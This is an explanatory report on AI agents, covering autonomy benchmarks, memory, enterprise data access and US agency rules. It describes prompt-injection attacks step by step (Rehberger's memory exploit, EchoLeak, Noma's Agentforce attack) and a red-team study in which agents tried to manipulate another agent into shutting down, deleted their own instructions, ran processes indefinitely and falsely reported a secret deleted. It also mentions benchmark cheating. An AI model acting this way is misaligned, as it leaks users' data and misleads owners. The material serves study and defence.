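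Cloud coding agents start work when someone gives them a task. OpenAI's Codex, released in May 2025, copied a project into an isolated environment, worked for up to about half an hour and returned proposed changes. Three days later, GitHub released a similar agent that started work when a programmer assigned it an item from the project's to-do list. With both, a person could review the finished work before adding it to the project. This review is a decent substitute for approving each step, because the reviewer can reject bad code. It works much less well for email, which the agent may have sent before anyone reviews it.

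OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the programmer Peter Steinberger, spread quickly in January 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it runs around the clock. A program called a gateway connects a model to messaging apps, tools, stored files and a scheduler. By default, the gateway sends the model a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes, a prompt to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model sends a set reply that the gateway hides from the user. Users can also schedule jobs for particular times, such as a briefing at 7 am.

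So an "always-on" agent is idle most of the time. The model may run for only a few moments, 48 times a day, while the gateway waits between runs. But the agent can edit its own checklist, so it can write down the next step of a long job and continue at the next heartbeat.

Agents can also start other agents. In February 2026 Anthropic began testing a Claude Code feature in which one agent divides a job among several others, and by late 2026 developers were running agents in large teams. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, according to Shapira and colleagues. That number doesn't show how many were active or how many posted without a person telling them to.

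### How big a job can an agent do alone?

Leaving an agent alone is useful only if it can finish the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure of this, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs the AI agent on each task six times, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. A simple version of the curve is:

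p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 40 hours and b is 1. The agent then has a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task, 80% for a 10-hour task, and 95% for a two-hour task.

The time horizon measures difficulty, so it can differ greatly from an agent's running time. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 40-hour task in a day. An agent could also check an inbox every half hour for a year without doing anything that would take a person more than five minutes.

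*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler et al., 2025) estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

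The interval was so wide partly because METR was running out of hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more. Cheating also made the measurements less reliable. METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number reliable.

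On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that added much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest value at about one human working week, for models including GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. This fits the earlier numbers fairly well, since going from 110 minutes to 40 hours in the 17 months between o3 and Astra would mean doubling about every 3.8 months.

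The trend is more certain than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With such an error, a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount doesn't always reflect the same progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

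Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which mostly have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own update gives similar evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

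METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. New hires gradually learn how things are done, and developers added memory partly so that agents could too.

### How a model remembers

Using a chatbot doesn't ordinarily change the model itself. When an assistant "remembers" something, other software has stored text and put it back into the model's input.

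The simplest kind of memory is a saved note. If a traveller mentions preferring aisle seats, the model can make a tool call that stores "prefers aisle seats", and the software includes that line in later conversations.

Notes on everything would eventually fill the input, so developers also use retrieval. In a common version, software splits old conversations into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the traveller asks about Denver, the software turns the question into numbers too, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds only those to the input. Retrieval can miss something important or return something out of date.

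An agent with access to files can also write its own. OpenClaw agents keep one file of long-term facts and a log for each day, and they have a tool for searching them. When a conversation gets too long, the software prompts the agent to save anything important, then compresses the text. It also gives the model files that describe its personality, tools and operating instructions. The agent can edit all of these, so anyone who can persuade it may be able to change its instructions.

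### ChatGPT's memory and Claude's

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of users in February 2024. It opened the feature to most Plus subscribers in April and to free users in September. This version saved notes that users could read, delete or turn off. Deleting a conversation didn't delete the notes saved from it. OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked.

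In April 2025, ChatGPT also began drawing on all of a user's past conversations, at first for paying users outside most of Europe. Users could turn this off separately, but they couldn't read what ChatGPT had gathered from old chats as they could with saved notes. In October, ChatGPT began managing the saved notes too, prioritizing some over others so that users no longer ran out of space.

Simon Willison disliked the April change. He had asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, a town he had mentioned in earlier chats. The sign was harmless, but Willison wanted to control what went into the model's input, and he couldn't tell what else from his history was affecting the results.

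Anthropic started more cautiously. In August 2025, it let Claude search old chats, but only when the user asked. It added automatic memory for business customers in September and for individual subscribers in October. Claude kept a summary that users could read and edit, with a separate summary for each project to keep one client's details out of another's work. Anthropic said it had tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations or help people get around its safeguards.

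Memory also made prompt injection more serious. Without it, a planted instruction usually lost its effect when the conversation ended. In September 2024 Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could get ChatGPT's Mac app to save an instruction in its memory. From then on, the app sent him whatever the user typed, even in new conversations. OpenAI blocked this way of sending out the data, but web pages could still plant false memories. Zhang and colleagues warn that threats can also lie dormant in agents and get past safety filters that check only the current step.

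OpenAI switched memory off when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 because of this risk. Two months later, Pulse used memory while working unattended, but it only did research and made suggestions.

### Two weeks with six agents

In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested agents that combined memory, a scheduler and wide access. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four using the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own remote computer and email account, and its owner and other people could message it on a chat server. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them fail.

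One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the linked page, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, agents were supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the date, Ash tried to manipulate another agent into shutting down by emailing it. Ash also removed people from the server because the researcher had put their names on a ban list, and shared the link with another agent without being asked. Someone inspecting the memory file on the first day would have found nothing wrong, because it held only a link.

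Gaps in Ash's memory also caused problems. When a researcher changed their display name to match the owner's, Ash detected that the account was different and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash had no record of the first attempt. This time Ash accepted the name and, when told to, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions.

In another test, a researcher who didn't own Ash told it a secret by email and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup. It asked the researcher twice to confirm but never asked its owner. After the reset, Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

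Other agents gave away private information. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but handed over the entire email that contained it. Agents also started tasks that had no set end. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it left two programs running indefinitely. Ash and another agent, Flux, exchanged messages for at least nine days after a researcher told each to reply to the other. They used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was probably small, but a team of busier agents could run up a large bill in the same way.

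The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, showed how much an agent's behaviour can depend on its history. The same researcher asked each to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira agreed. They ran on the same model but had different past conversations, although chance could also explain the difference. After they compared notes, Mira said it would refuse such requests from that researcher in future. Nobody had changed the model or its settings, so a safety test of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release could not have predicted exactly how either agent would respond.

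The agents resisted some attacks. One rejected instructions hidden in code and in an image, as well as more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Another refused to forge an email's sender, and Jarvis wouldn't alter stored emails even though it could reach them. Doug and Mira rejected a false claim that someone had stolen their owner's account. But they checked by asking that same account, so a real thief could have reassured them.

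Shapira and colleagues looked for things that could go wrong and didn't try to estimate how often they would. They gave the agents very broad permissions but kept them on isolated computers. By default, an OpenClaw installation on someone's own computer can reach all of that person's files and logins.

The study is weaker evidence about unattended work, because people started most of the agents' actions and the heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed. Even after an update fixed some of the bugs, the agents rarely used these features to pursue a goal unless someone told them exactly how. They tended to ask for detailed instructions instead.

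### Did anyone ask for a separate decision?

Companies mostly presented these features as conveniences. OpenAI said memory would save people from repeating themselves and that Codex could work on many tasks at the same time. Both benefits are real, but the usefulness of memory isn't enough to decide whether an agent with access to someone's email should have it.

People had warned of the risks beforehand. In 2023 Auto-GPT's instructions warned that its continuous mode was potentially dangerous because the program might run forever or do things its user wouldn't normally authorise. That December, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed seven practices for running agents. According to a summary by Shapira and colleagues, these included human approval for high-stakes decisions, automatic monitoring and a way to shut an agent down partway through a task. The practices would have restricted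 an unattended agent considerably, but developers were free to ignore them.

In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face went further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argued that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and opposed building agents that could write and run their own code without human limits. OpenClaw arguably came close to being such an agent within a year. Later in 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which each agent may operate. A company would then have had to justify unattended operation separately, rather than rely on the model's general safety tests.

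OpenAI's choice to leave memory out of ChatGPT agent was the closest thing to a separate decision about memory, though the company made it alone.

It's harder to say who could have made such a decision about OpenClaw, because Steinberger published the code, users chose how much access to give it, and AI companies supplied the models. Shapira and colleagues judged that OpenClaw's agents took actions suited to a high level of autonomy but couldn't recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to a person. They acknowledged that restricting autonomy makes agents less valuable, but called the restriction "critical for unguarded deployments".

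## What access did companies give agents to their data and business systems?

OpenClaw's users decided what their agents could reach. In a large company, the model's developer, the maker of the software that runs the agent, and the company's own administrators all influence what an agent can reach. Between 2023 and 2026, companies went from letting AI search their documents to letting agents update customer records and issue refunds, and they gave many of those agents their own accounts.

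### Accounts, connectors, approvals and logs

An agent needs credentials to use business software, which checks who is asking before it shows or changes anything. Microsoft describes three arrangements. An agent can act on behalf of an employee, using that person's access while it handles a request. It can act as an application with its own permissions. Or it can have a user identity, so that colleagues can add it to a chat or share a document with it. Microsoft describes this last kind of access as "persistent, accumulative". The agent can keep access to what people share with it, and may end up with more access than anyone would have granted at once.

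Connectors carry an agent's requests to email, document stores and databases. Microsoft says agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making company agents, can work across more than 1,400 systems.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) covers agents that employees build in ChatGPT and share with colleagues in ChatGPT or the messaging app Slack. In ChatGPT, an agent can use the connections of the person asking, so it reaches only what that person can already open. Slack can't pause to let each person sign in, so agents there generally use a shared connection or one that their builder set up, which may expose the builder's files to the whole channel. OpenAI lets administrators decide who may publish agents with shared connections.

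By default, a person must approve any action that changes something, but the agent's builder can alter that. Administrators can switch off particular actions for the whole company. They can also limit the values an action accepts, such as an amount of money.

OpenAI logs each run, each request to a connected app and each change to the agent's memory. About 99% of events reach the log within half an hour, which is soon enough to investigate a bad payment but usually too late to stop it. Some monitoring tools can block a Copilot Studio agent's actions in real time, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst of Microsoft's products.

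### One standard for every connection

Developers used to build most connections between agents and companies' data and business systems one at a time. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Fidji Simo recalled that when she ran the delivery company Instacart, her teams spent months integrating each AI tool they chose, and the tools still couldn't work together.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI systems to company data. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* described even the best models as "trapped behind information silos and legacy systems". People who favoured boxing had wanted AI systems to be isolated, but Anthropic treated isolation from company data as an engineering problem to solve.

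A company with 5 AI applications and 20 business systems could need 100 pieces of software to connect every application to every system separately. With a common standard, each application and each system needs only one, for a total of 25.

The owner of a system, or anyone with access to it, runs a small program called an MCP server. When an AI application connects, the server sends a list of its tools (Willison, 2024). The server then carries out the model's tool calls.

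Anthropic supplied ready-made MCP servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a common type of database. Its announcement was mostly about helping models find information, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools* (2024) noted that models could also modify data in connected applications. MCP therefore never had a read-only stage like the one OpenAI imposed on ChatGPT's first browser.

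MCP spread quickly. Stein found, in the study of 177,436 tools, that an outside developer published a Google Calendar server within two weeks of the standard's release, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own chatbots. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in the spring of 2025.

MCP standardises how an agent makes requests, but the server's owner and the company decide what the agent can access. A company's approval of a server can go out of date because the owner can add tools later. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators can choose in advance to accept all new actions, only those that read data, or none, though some apps don't offer this choice.

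Companies can also bypass connectors with computer use. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI promoted computer use as a strength of GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that use healthcare software through computer use.

### From search to action

When Microsoft 365 Copilot went on sale to companies in November 2023, it mainly searched an employee's email, chats and files, summarised them and drafted text. In October 2024 Microsoft announced that agents made in Copilot Studio would be able to start work without a person asking, on a schedule or in response to an event in another system, and choose their own steps. The employee who made an agent chose its instructions, the information it could use and the actions it could take, while administrators could control who could make and share agents.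 At an early customer, the British pet care chain Pets at Home, an agent compiled cases of possible losses and skilled staff reviewed them.

By 2026 Microsoft was giving each Copilot Studio agent its own account and mailbox. It also made the agent's owner the account's sponsor, which it said was for accountability. In October 2026 Microsoft announced agents that start work when needed, remember earlier work and belong to the organisation. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, described them as lasting beyond any one person's role or tenure. This is convenient for the company, but an agent may still be working long after the person who understood it has left.

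Salesforce, whose software many companies use for customer records, released Agentforce in the autumn of 2024. Its earlier assistant had mostly helped staff, but Agentforce agents could deal with customers directly and update records, using actions that the company using them had switched on. According to Frontier's *Salesforce Expands Agentforce Coworker* (2026), Salesforce connected its agent for employees to office software and gave it a lasting conversation history on 4 November 2026.

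In February, OpenAI (2026) launched its own platform, also called Frontier, with Uber, HP and the insurer State Farm among the first customers. It connects agents to customer records, support tickets, data warehouses and internal applications. OpenAI argued that the models were already intelligent enough and that companies were held back by how they built and ran agents. It compared setting up an agent to hiring an employee, who gets training, feedback and limited access to systems.

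Google introduced Agentspace in December 2024 to search for information across a company's systems. In October 2025, it made Agentspace part of Gemini Enterprise, where employees can also build and run agents.

| Platform | What an agent can read | What it can change | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Email, chats, files and connected systems | Office documents and records in connected systems | The agent's maker, within administrators' rules |
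| Salesforce Agentforce | Customer records and help articles | Customer records, support cases and orders | The company's Salesforce administrators |
| OpenAI Frontier | Customer records, tickets, data warehouses and internal apps | Files, code and whatever its tools allow | The customer, often with help from OpenAI's engineers |
| Google Gemini Enterprise | Google or Microsoft office files and other connected systems | Messages, calendars and records, where a connector allows it | The company's administrators |

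Microsoft (2026) reported that by November 2026, companies had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a product it launched in May for keeping track of agents. These are registrations, so many of the agents may do very little. Microsoft was also giving identities to agents from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, so that a company could list them all in one place and revoke an agent's access without changing an employee's.

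In late 2026, OpenAI generally kept new apps off in Enterprise workspaces until an administrator enabled them. New apps were on by default in the cheaper Business plan, whose customers were the least likely to have a security team. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, administrators could require the model to ask permission before every action, before making changes, or only before riskier actions. They could also let it do everything in a particular app without asking, but the standard menu didn't offer this setting for all apps at once.

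### A refund agent in four stages

Imagine a shop that gets 1,000 refund requests a week and wants an agent to handle them. It could extend the agent's access in stages:

| Stage | What the agent can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the order and the refund policy, and draft a reply | Edits and sends the reply, and issues the refund |
| 2 | Send replies and prepare refunds | Approves each refund |
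| 3 | Issue refunds of up to $50 | Approves larger refunds |
| 4 | Issue refunds of up to $500 | Reviews a sample afterwards |

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends that developers rate each tool by whether it can change things, whether the change is reversible and how much money is involved. It also recommends that people oversee large refunds and other high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". OpenAI doesn't say how much confidence is enough, so a shop that uses an agent for refunds has to choose its own threshold. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 2% of the agent's refunds were wrong, the shop could keep reviewing them until about 150 in a row were correct.

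An example with invented figures shows where the limit might go. Suppose 800 of the weekly requests are small, averaging $30, and 200 are large, averaging $250. The agent gets 2% of requests wrong, its only errors are overpayments, and having a person review a request costs $1.50.

Reviewing the small refunds would cost $1,200 a week and could prevent at most $480 in losses, so the shop should let the agent issue them. Reviewing the large ones would cost $300 and could prevent up to $1,000, so a person should stay involved, as long as they catch at least 30% of the mistakes. The testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment caught 13.6%. At that rate, the shop would spend $300 on review to save $136. Moving to stage 4 might then seem sensible, but it would be better to hire a better reviewer or show them fewer requests.

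The shop also has to plan for people who cheat. OpenAI's guide includes an example of a customer who tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. A clever enough message might get the model to ignore an instruction to stay under $50, but a $50 limit in the payment software will block the request whatever the model writes. To guard against repeated $49 claims, the shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds and a rule against refunding the same order twice.

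Three parties have made decisions by this point. The model's developer trained it to follow the shop's instructions and resist tricks, without knowing about the shop's kettles or its $50 refund limit. The platform's maker made refunds require approval by default and decided whether the shop could cap their amount. The shop chose which records the agent could open, set the $50 limit and decided when to move to the next stage.

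One company may fill two of these roles. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a service for building customer-facing agents that can, for example, resolve billing problems. The business using Presence sets the policies, and OpenAI's engineers help connect its systems and set permissions. Teams can test a new refund policy in simulated conversations before applying it to real customers. OpenAI says a deployment can include a way to return to the previous version, and that each one needs a security review and approval before launch. Someone at the business must therefore explicitly decide to launch the agent, a step that most releases in this history did not require.

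### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published details of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An attacker could steal company data by sending one email, and the employee who received it didn't have to open it or click on anything. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker wrote an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as though they were meant for the human recipient. This got them past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.
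2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with confidential files.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot put confidential text into the web address of an image in its reply.
4. The employee's app tried to load the image automatically, which sent the address, and the text inside it, to the attacker. The request went through a Microsoft service that the app already trusted.

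Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published its findings, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customer had been attacked. The fix closed this particular route. Broader defences include keeping outside email away from requests that involve confidential files and stopping the app from loading addresses that a model has written.

The attack resembles the one Johann Rehberger had demonstrated on ChatGPT's plugins two years earlier, but it targeted company files instead of a personal inbox. That September another security firm, Noma Security, carried out a similar attack on Agentforce. It hid instructions in a web form for sales enquiries and got Agentforce to send customer data to a domain on Salesforce's approved list, which the researchers had bought for $5 after its registration lapsed. Salesforce responded by enforcing a stricter list of trusted addresses.

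### What surveys have found

Independent figures are scarcer and older than vendors' figures. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 people, 23% said their organisation was scaling up an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with agents. McKinsey advises companies on AI and was building its own agent with Microsoft, so it wasn't neutral, though it had less reason to exaggerate than a software company.

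A survey of 306 practitioners, which Stein cites, found that companies mostly used agents for tasks with few steps. About two thirds of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Many companies were evidently more cautious than the product launches suggested, at least in 2025.

The best-known figure on agents exceeding their permissions comes from a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals by SailPoint, which sells software for managing access. Eighty percent said their company's agents had done something unintended, and 39% said an agent had reached a system it wasn't authorised to use. SailPoint profits from worry about such incidents, and a company was counted even if it had only one minor incident. The survey is decent evidence that these incidents were common across companies, but it doesn't measure how often any one agent misbehaved or how much damage resulted.

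### Productivity, existing permissions and human approval

Vendors' main argument for giving agents access is that it saves time and money. In October 2024 Microsoft reported in *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before* that the telecoms company Lumen expected Copilot to save it $50 million a year. OpenAI says its Presence service resolves 75% of calls to OpenAI's own English-language support line without human help. Both figures were published by the companies selling the products, and Lumen's was a projection. The three outside companies listed under "Proven in leading enterprises" on OpenAI's launch page for Presence were still exploring or testing the service.

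There is good independent evidence for the first stage of the refund example. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more issues an hour on average. The assistant only suggested replies and the workers decided what to send, so a company can gain substantially without letting AI change anything. An agent that also issues the refund probably saves more, but independent researchers haven't measured the extra saving nearly as well.

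Vendors also point out that agents work within the permissions a company has already set. This protects data when an agent works on an employee's behalf, because the agent can't open a file that the employee can't. But companies set those permissions with people in mind, and people rarely look through everything they are allowed to open. Microsoft reported in 2023 that accounts in the cloud systems it had examined used 1% of the permissions they held. An agent can search everything the unused permissions cover in seconds. EchoLeak needed no extra permissions, because Copilot was already allowed to read every file it leaked.

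Existing permissions help even less when an agent has its own account, because someone has to decide from scratch what it may access. OpenAI says agent identities let a company limit access to exactly what each task requires. They make that possible, but a busy administrator may find it easier to copy an employee's permissions.

Requiring human approval for consequential actions makes sense for a large refund, but it doesn't prevent leaks like EchoLeak, in which the only action was displaying an answer. People can also change the approval settings. In an earlier version of its page on admin controls, OpenAI listed "Never ask" as an option for some apps, but said it might block especially risky actions. The employee who builds a workspace agent decides when it has to ask for approval, within limits set by administrators, and may well be the person whose work the approvals interrupt. OpenAI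 advises administrators to agree on rules for review, approval and reversing mistakes before they widely release an agent that can change other systems, but it lets them decide what those rules are.

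## How did AI models enter US civilian agencies?

A company can usually give an AI agent access to the company's records without outside approval, but a US government agency has to follow rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. Since 2024, OMB has required extra safeguards for some uses of AI and told agencies to stop any such use that lacks them. The rules depend on how much an AI system's output affects people, and hardly at all on whether the system can act by itself.

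### Two administrations, similar safeguards

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted more than 100 requirements for agencies in it. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into working rules with memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memo required agencies to add safeguards wherever AI affected people's safety or rights. OMB presumed that certain uses in election infrastructure, self-driving vehicles, medicine and biometric identification did so, according to IAPP's *U.S. OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*.

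President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. Despite its different tone, the new memo kept most of the safeguards, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* pointed out.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
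| Uses that need safeguards | AI that affects people's safety or rights | "High-impact" AI, the principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on, for example, rights, health or access to services |
| Who can waive a safeguard | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency's chief AI officer |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, unless OMB granted up to a year more | 3 April 2026 |
| If the agency doesn't comply | It must stop using the AI | It must stop using the AI |

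Under M-25-21, an agency must test a high-impact system before using it and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

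To waive a safeguard, the chief AI officer must explain in writing why the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, but nobody outside the agency has to agree to the waiver. MeriTalk reported that the White House wanted the same officers who can waive these safeguards to be "change agents and AI advocates".

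OMB also gave agencies a lot of time. It granted year-long extensions for 206 AI uses under the first memo, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Before those extensions ran out, the second memo set a new deadline of April 2026.

A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to judge early whether a system they are buying is likely to have high-impact uses. In December 2025 OMB added a requirement that language models be "truth-seeking", and Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies. That requirement covers what models write and has little bearing on what an AI agent may do.

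Agencies were still working with the high-impact category in late August 2026. A month later the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" along with an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

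### What is a "principal basis"?

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to summarise claims, and a caseworker reads each file and decides. The AI's output probably isn't the principal basis for the decision. It probably is if the AI recommends an answer and the caseworker nearly always accepts it. OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Most real cases fall between these two examples, and the agency itself decides how to classify them.

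Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, thinks the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The wording matters in hiring, for example. OMB lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact use, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

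The change in wording exempted some uses from the safeguards. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found that 85% of those that needed safeguards in 2024 still needed them in 2025. Agencies had downgraded 32, including a system that helps FBI field offices sort through threats. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

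Compliance is harder to judge. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. But a blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped a test, and agencies first published these inventories before the April deadline. Around that deadline, several agencies added detail, and some removed the high-impact label instead. NASA told FedScoop that it had flagged three uses as potentially high-impact, but that a thorough assessment found they didn't meet the criteria.

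### ChatGPT for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that each agency could use ChatGPT for a year for $1. Anthropic matched the price, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. The same month GSA opened USAi, a free platform where agencies could try models from several companies before choosing one. In 2026 the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

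A dollar covers almost none of the cost of running a chatbot for a large department. The companies presumably hoped that agencies would grow dependent on their products and pay more later. Agencies were not well prepared to negotiate those later prices. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that agencies start collecting lessons from their AI purchases, which they weren't doing regularly. All four agencies in the review agreed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026), which also mentioned that the overall cost of AI was hard to work out.

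Even when a licence is cheap, an agency needs an authorisation to operate before it can use a cloud service. In this authorisation, a senior official formally accepts the security risk. A government-wide programme called FedRAMP lets agencies reuse much of a service's earlier security review. OMB keeps this authorisation separate from the AI safeguards, so an agency that is satisfied a chatbot is secure might still have to test whether it treats claimants fairly.

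An OMB official told an audience in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees by the end of 2025. The official was relieved that government could, for once, use technology while it was still new.

### What the inventories count

Civilian agencies publish a list of their AI uses every year. For 2025 they reported 3,611, up 105% from 2024 according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), or 69% according to Brookings. The percentages differ because they are based on different totals for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133. The 1,757 figure seems to be an early count that left out several departments.

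Even the smaller increase exaggerates the change. More than a quarter of the growth came from NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects it hadn't reported before. Only 1,818 of the uses were in pilots or full operation, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). But the inventories leave out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, brought into agencies.

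The lists do not clearly separate text assistance from systems that act. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts 20 everyday uses from individual reporting unless they are high-impact. Most involve text, such as drafting, summarising and transcribing, but the 20 also include booking travel, managing social media posts and implementing cybersecurity controls, which can involve actions. For uses that agencies report individually, OMB asks about personal data and, for high-impact systems in use, about testing and fail-safes. It does not ask which actions a system can take without approval.

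The high-impact category is the best available count of AI that helps to make decisions. It contains 445 uses, or 12% of the total, and includes older kinds of AI as well as language models. Most everyday use of language models still seems to be help with text. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* describes five common uses: answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, transcribing meetings and revising text.

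### From Elsa to agents at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went from an AI assistant to AI agents in six months. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for all staff, from scientific reviewers to inspectors. Some employees told the health news site STAT that the launch was "rushed" and lacked guardrails, according to RAPS's *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool Elsa*. A reviewer who had tried Elsa said it seemed to answer questions accurately.

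That December, the FDA gave every employee access to AI agents. The agency said the agents could help with tasks including premarket product reviews, inspections and meeting management. Use was voluntary, and the agency promised human oversight. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews* reports that a spokesperson told STAT the tool was "exploratory" and that the agents don't make regulatory decisions.

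In May 2026 the FDA combined more than 40 sources of applications and submissions into one platform and began connecting Elsa to it. Until then, employees had uploaded documents to each chat. The agency's chief AI officer said, "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," although the connection was still in progress. Staff could also build custom agents.

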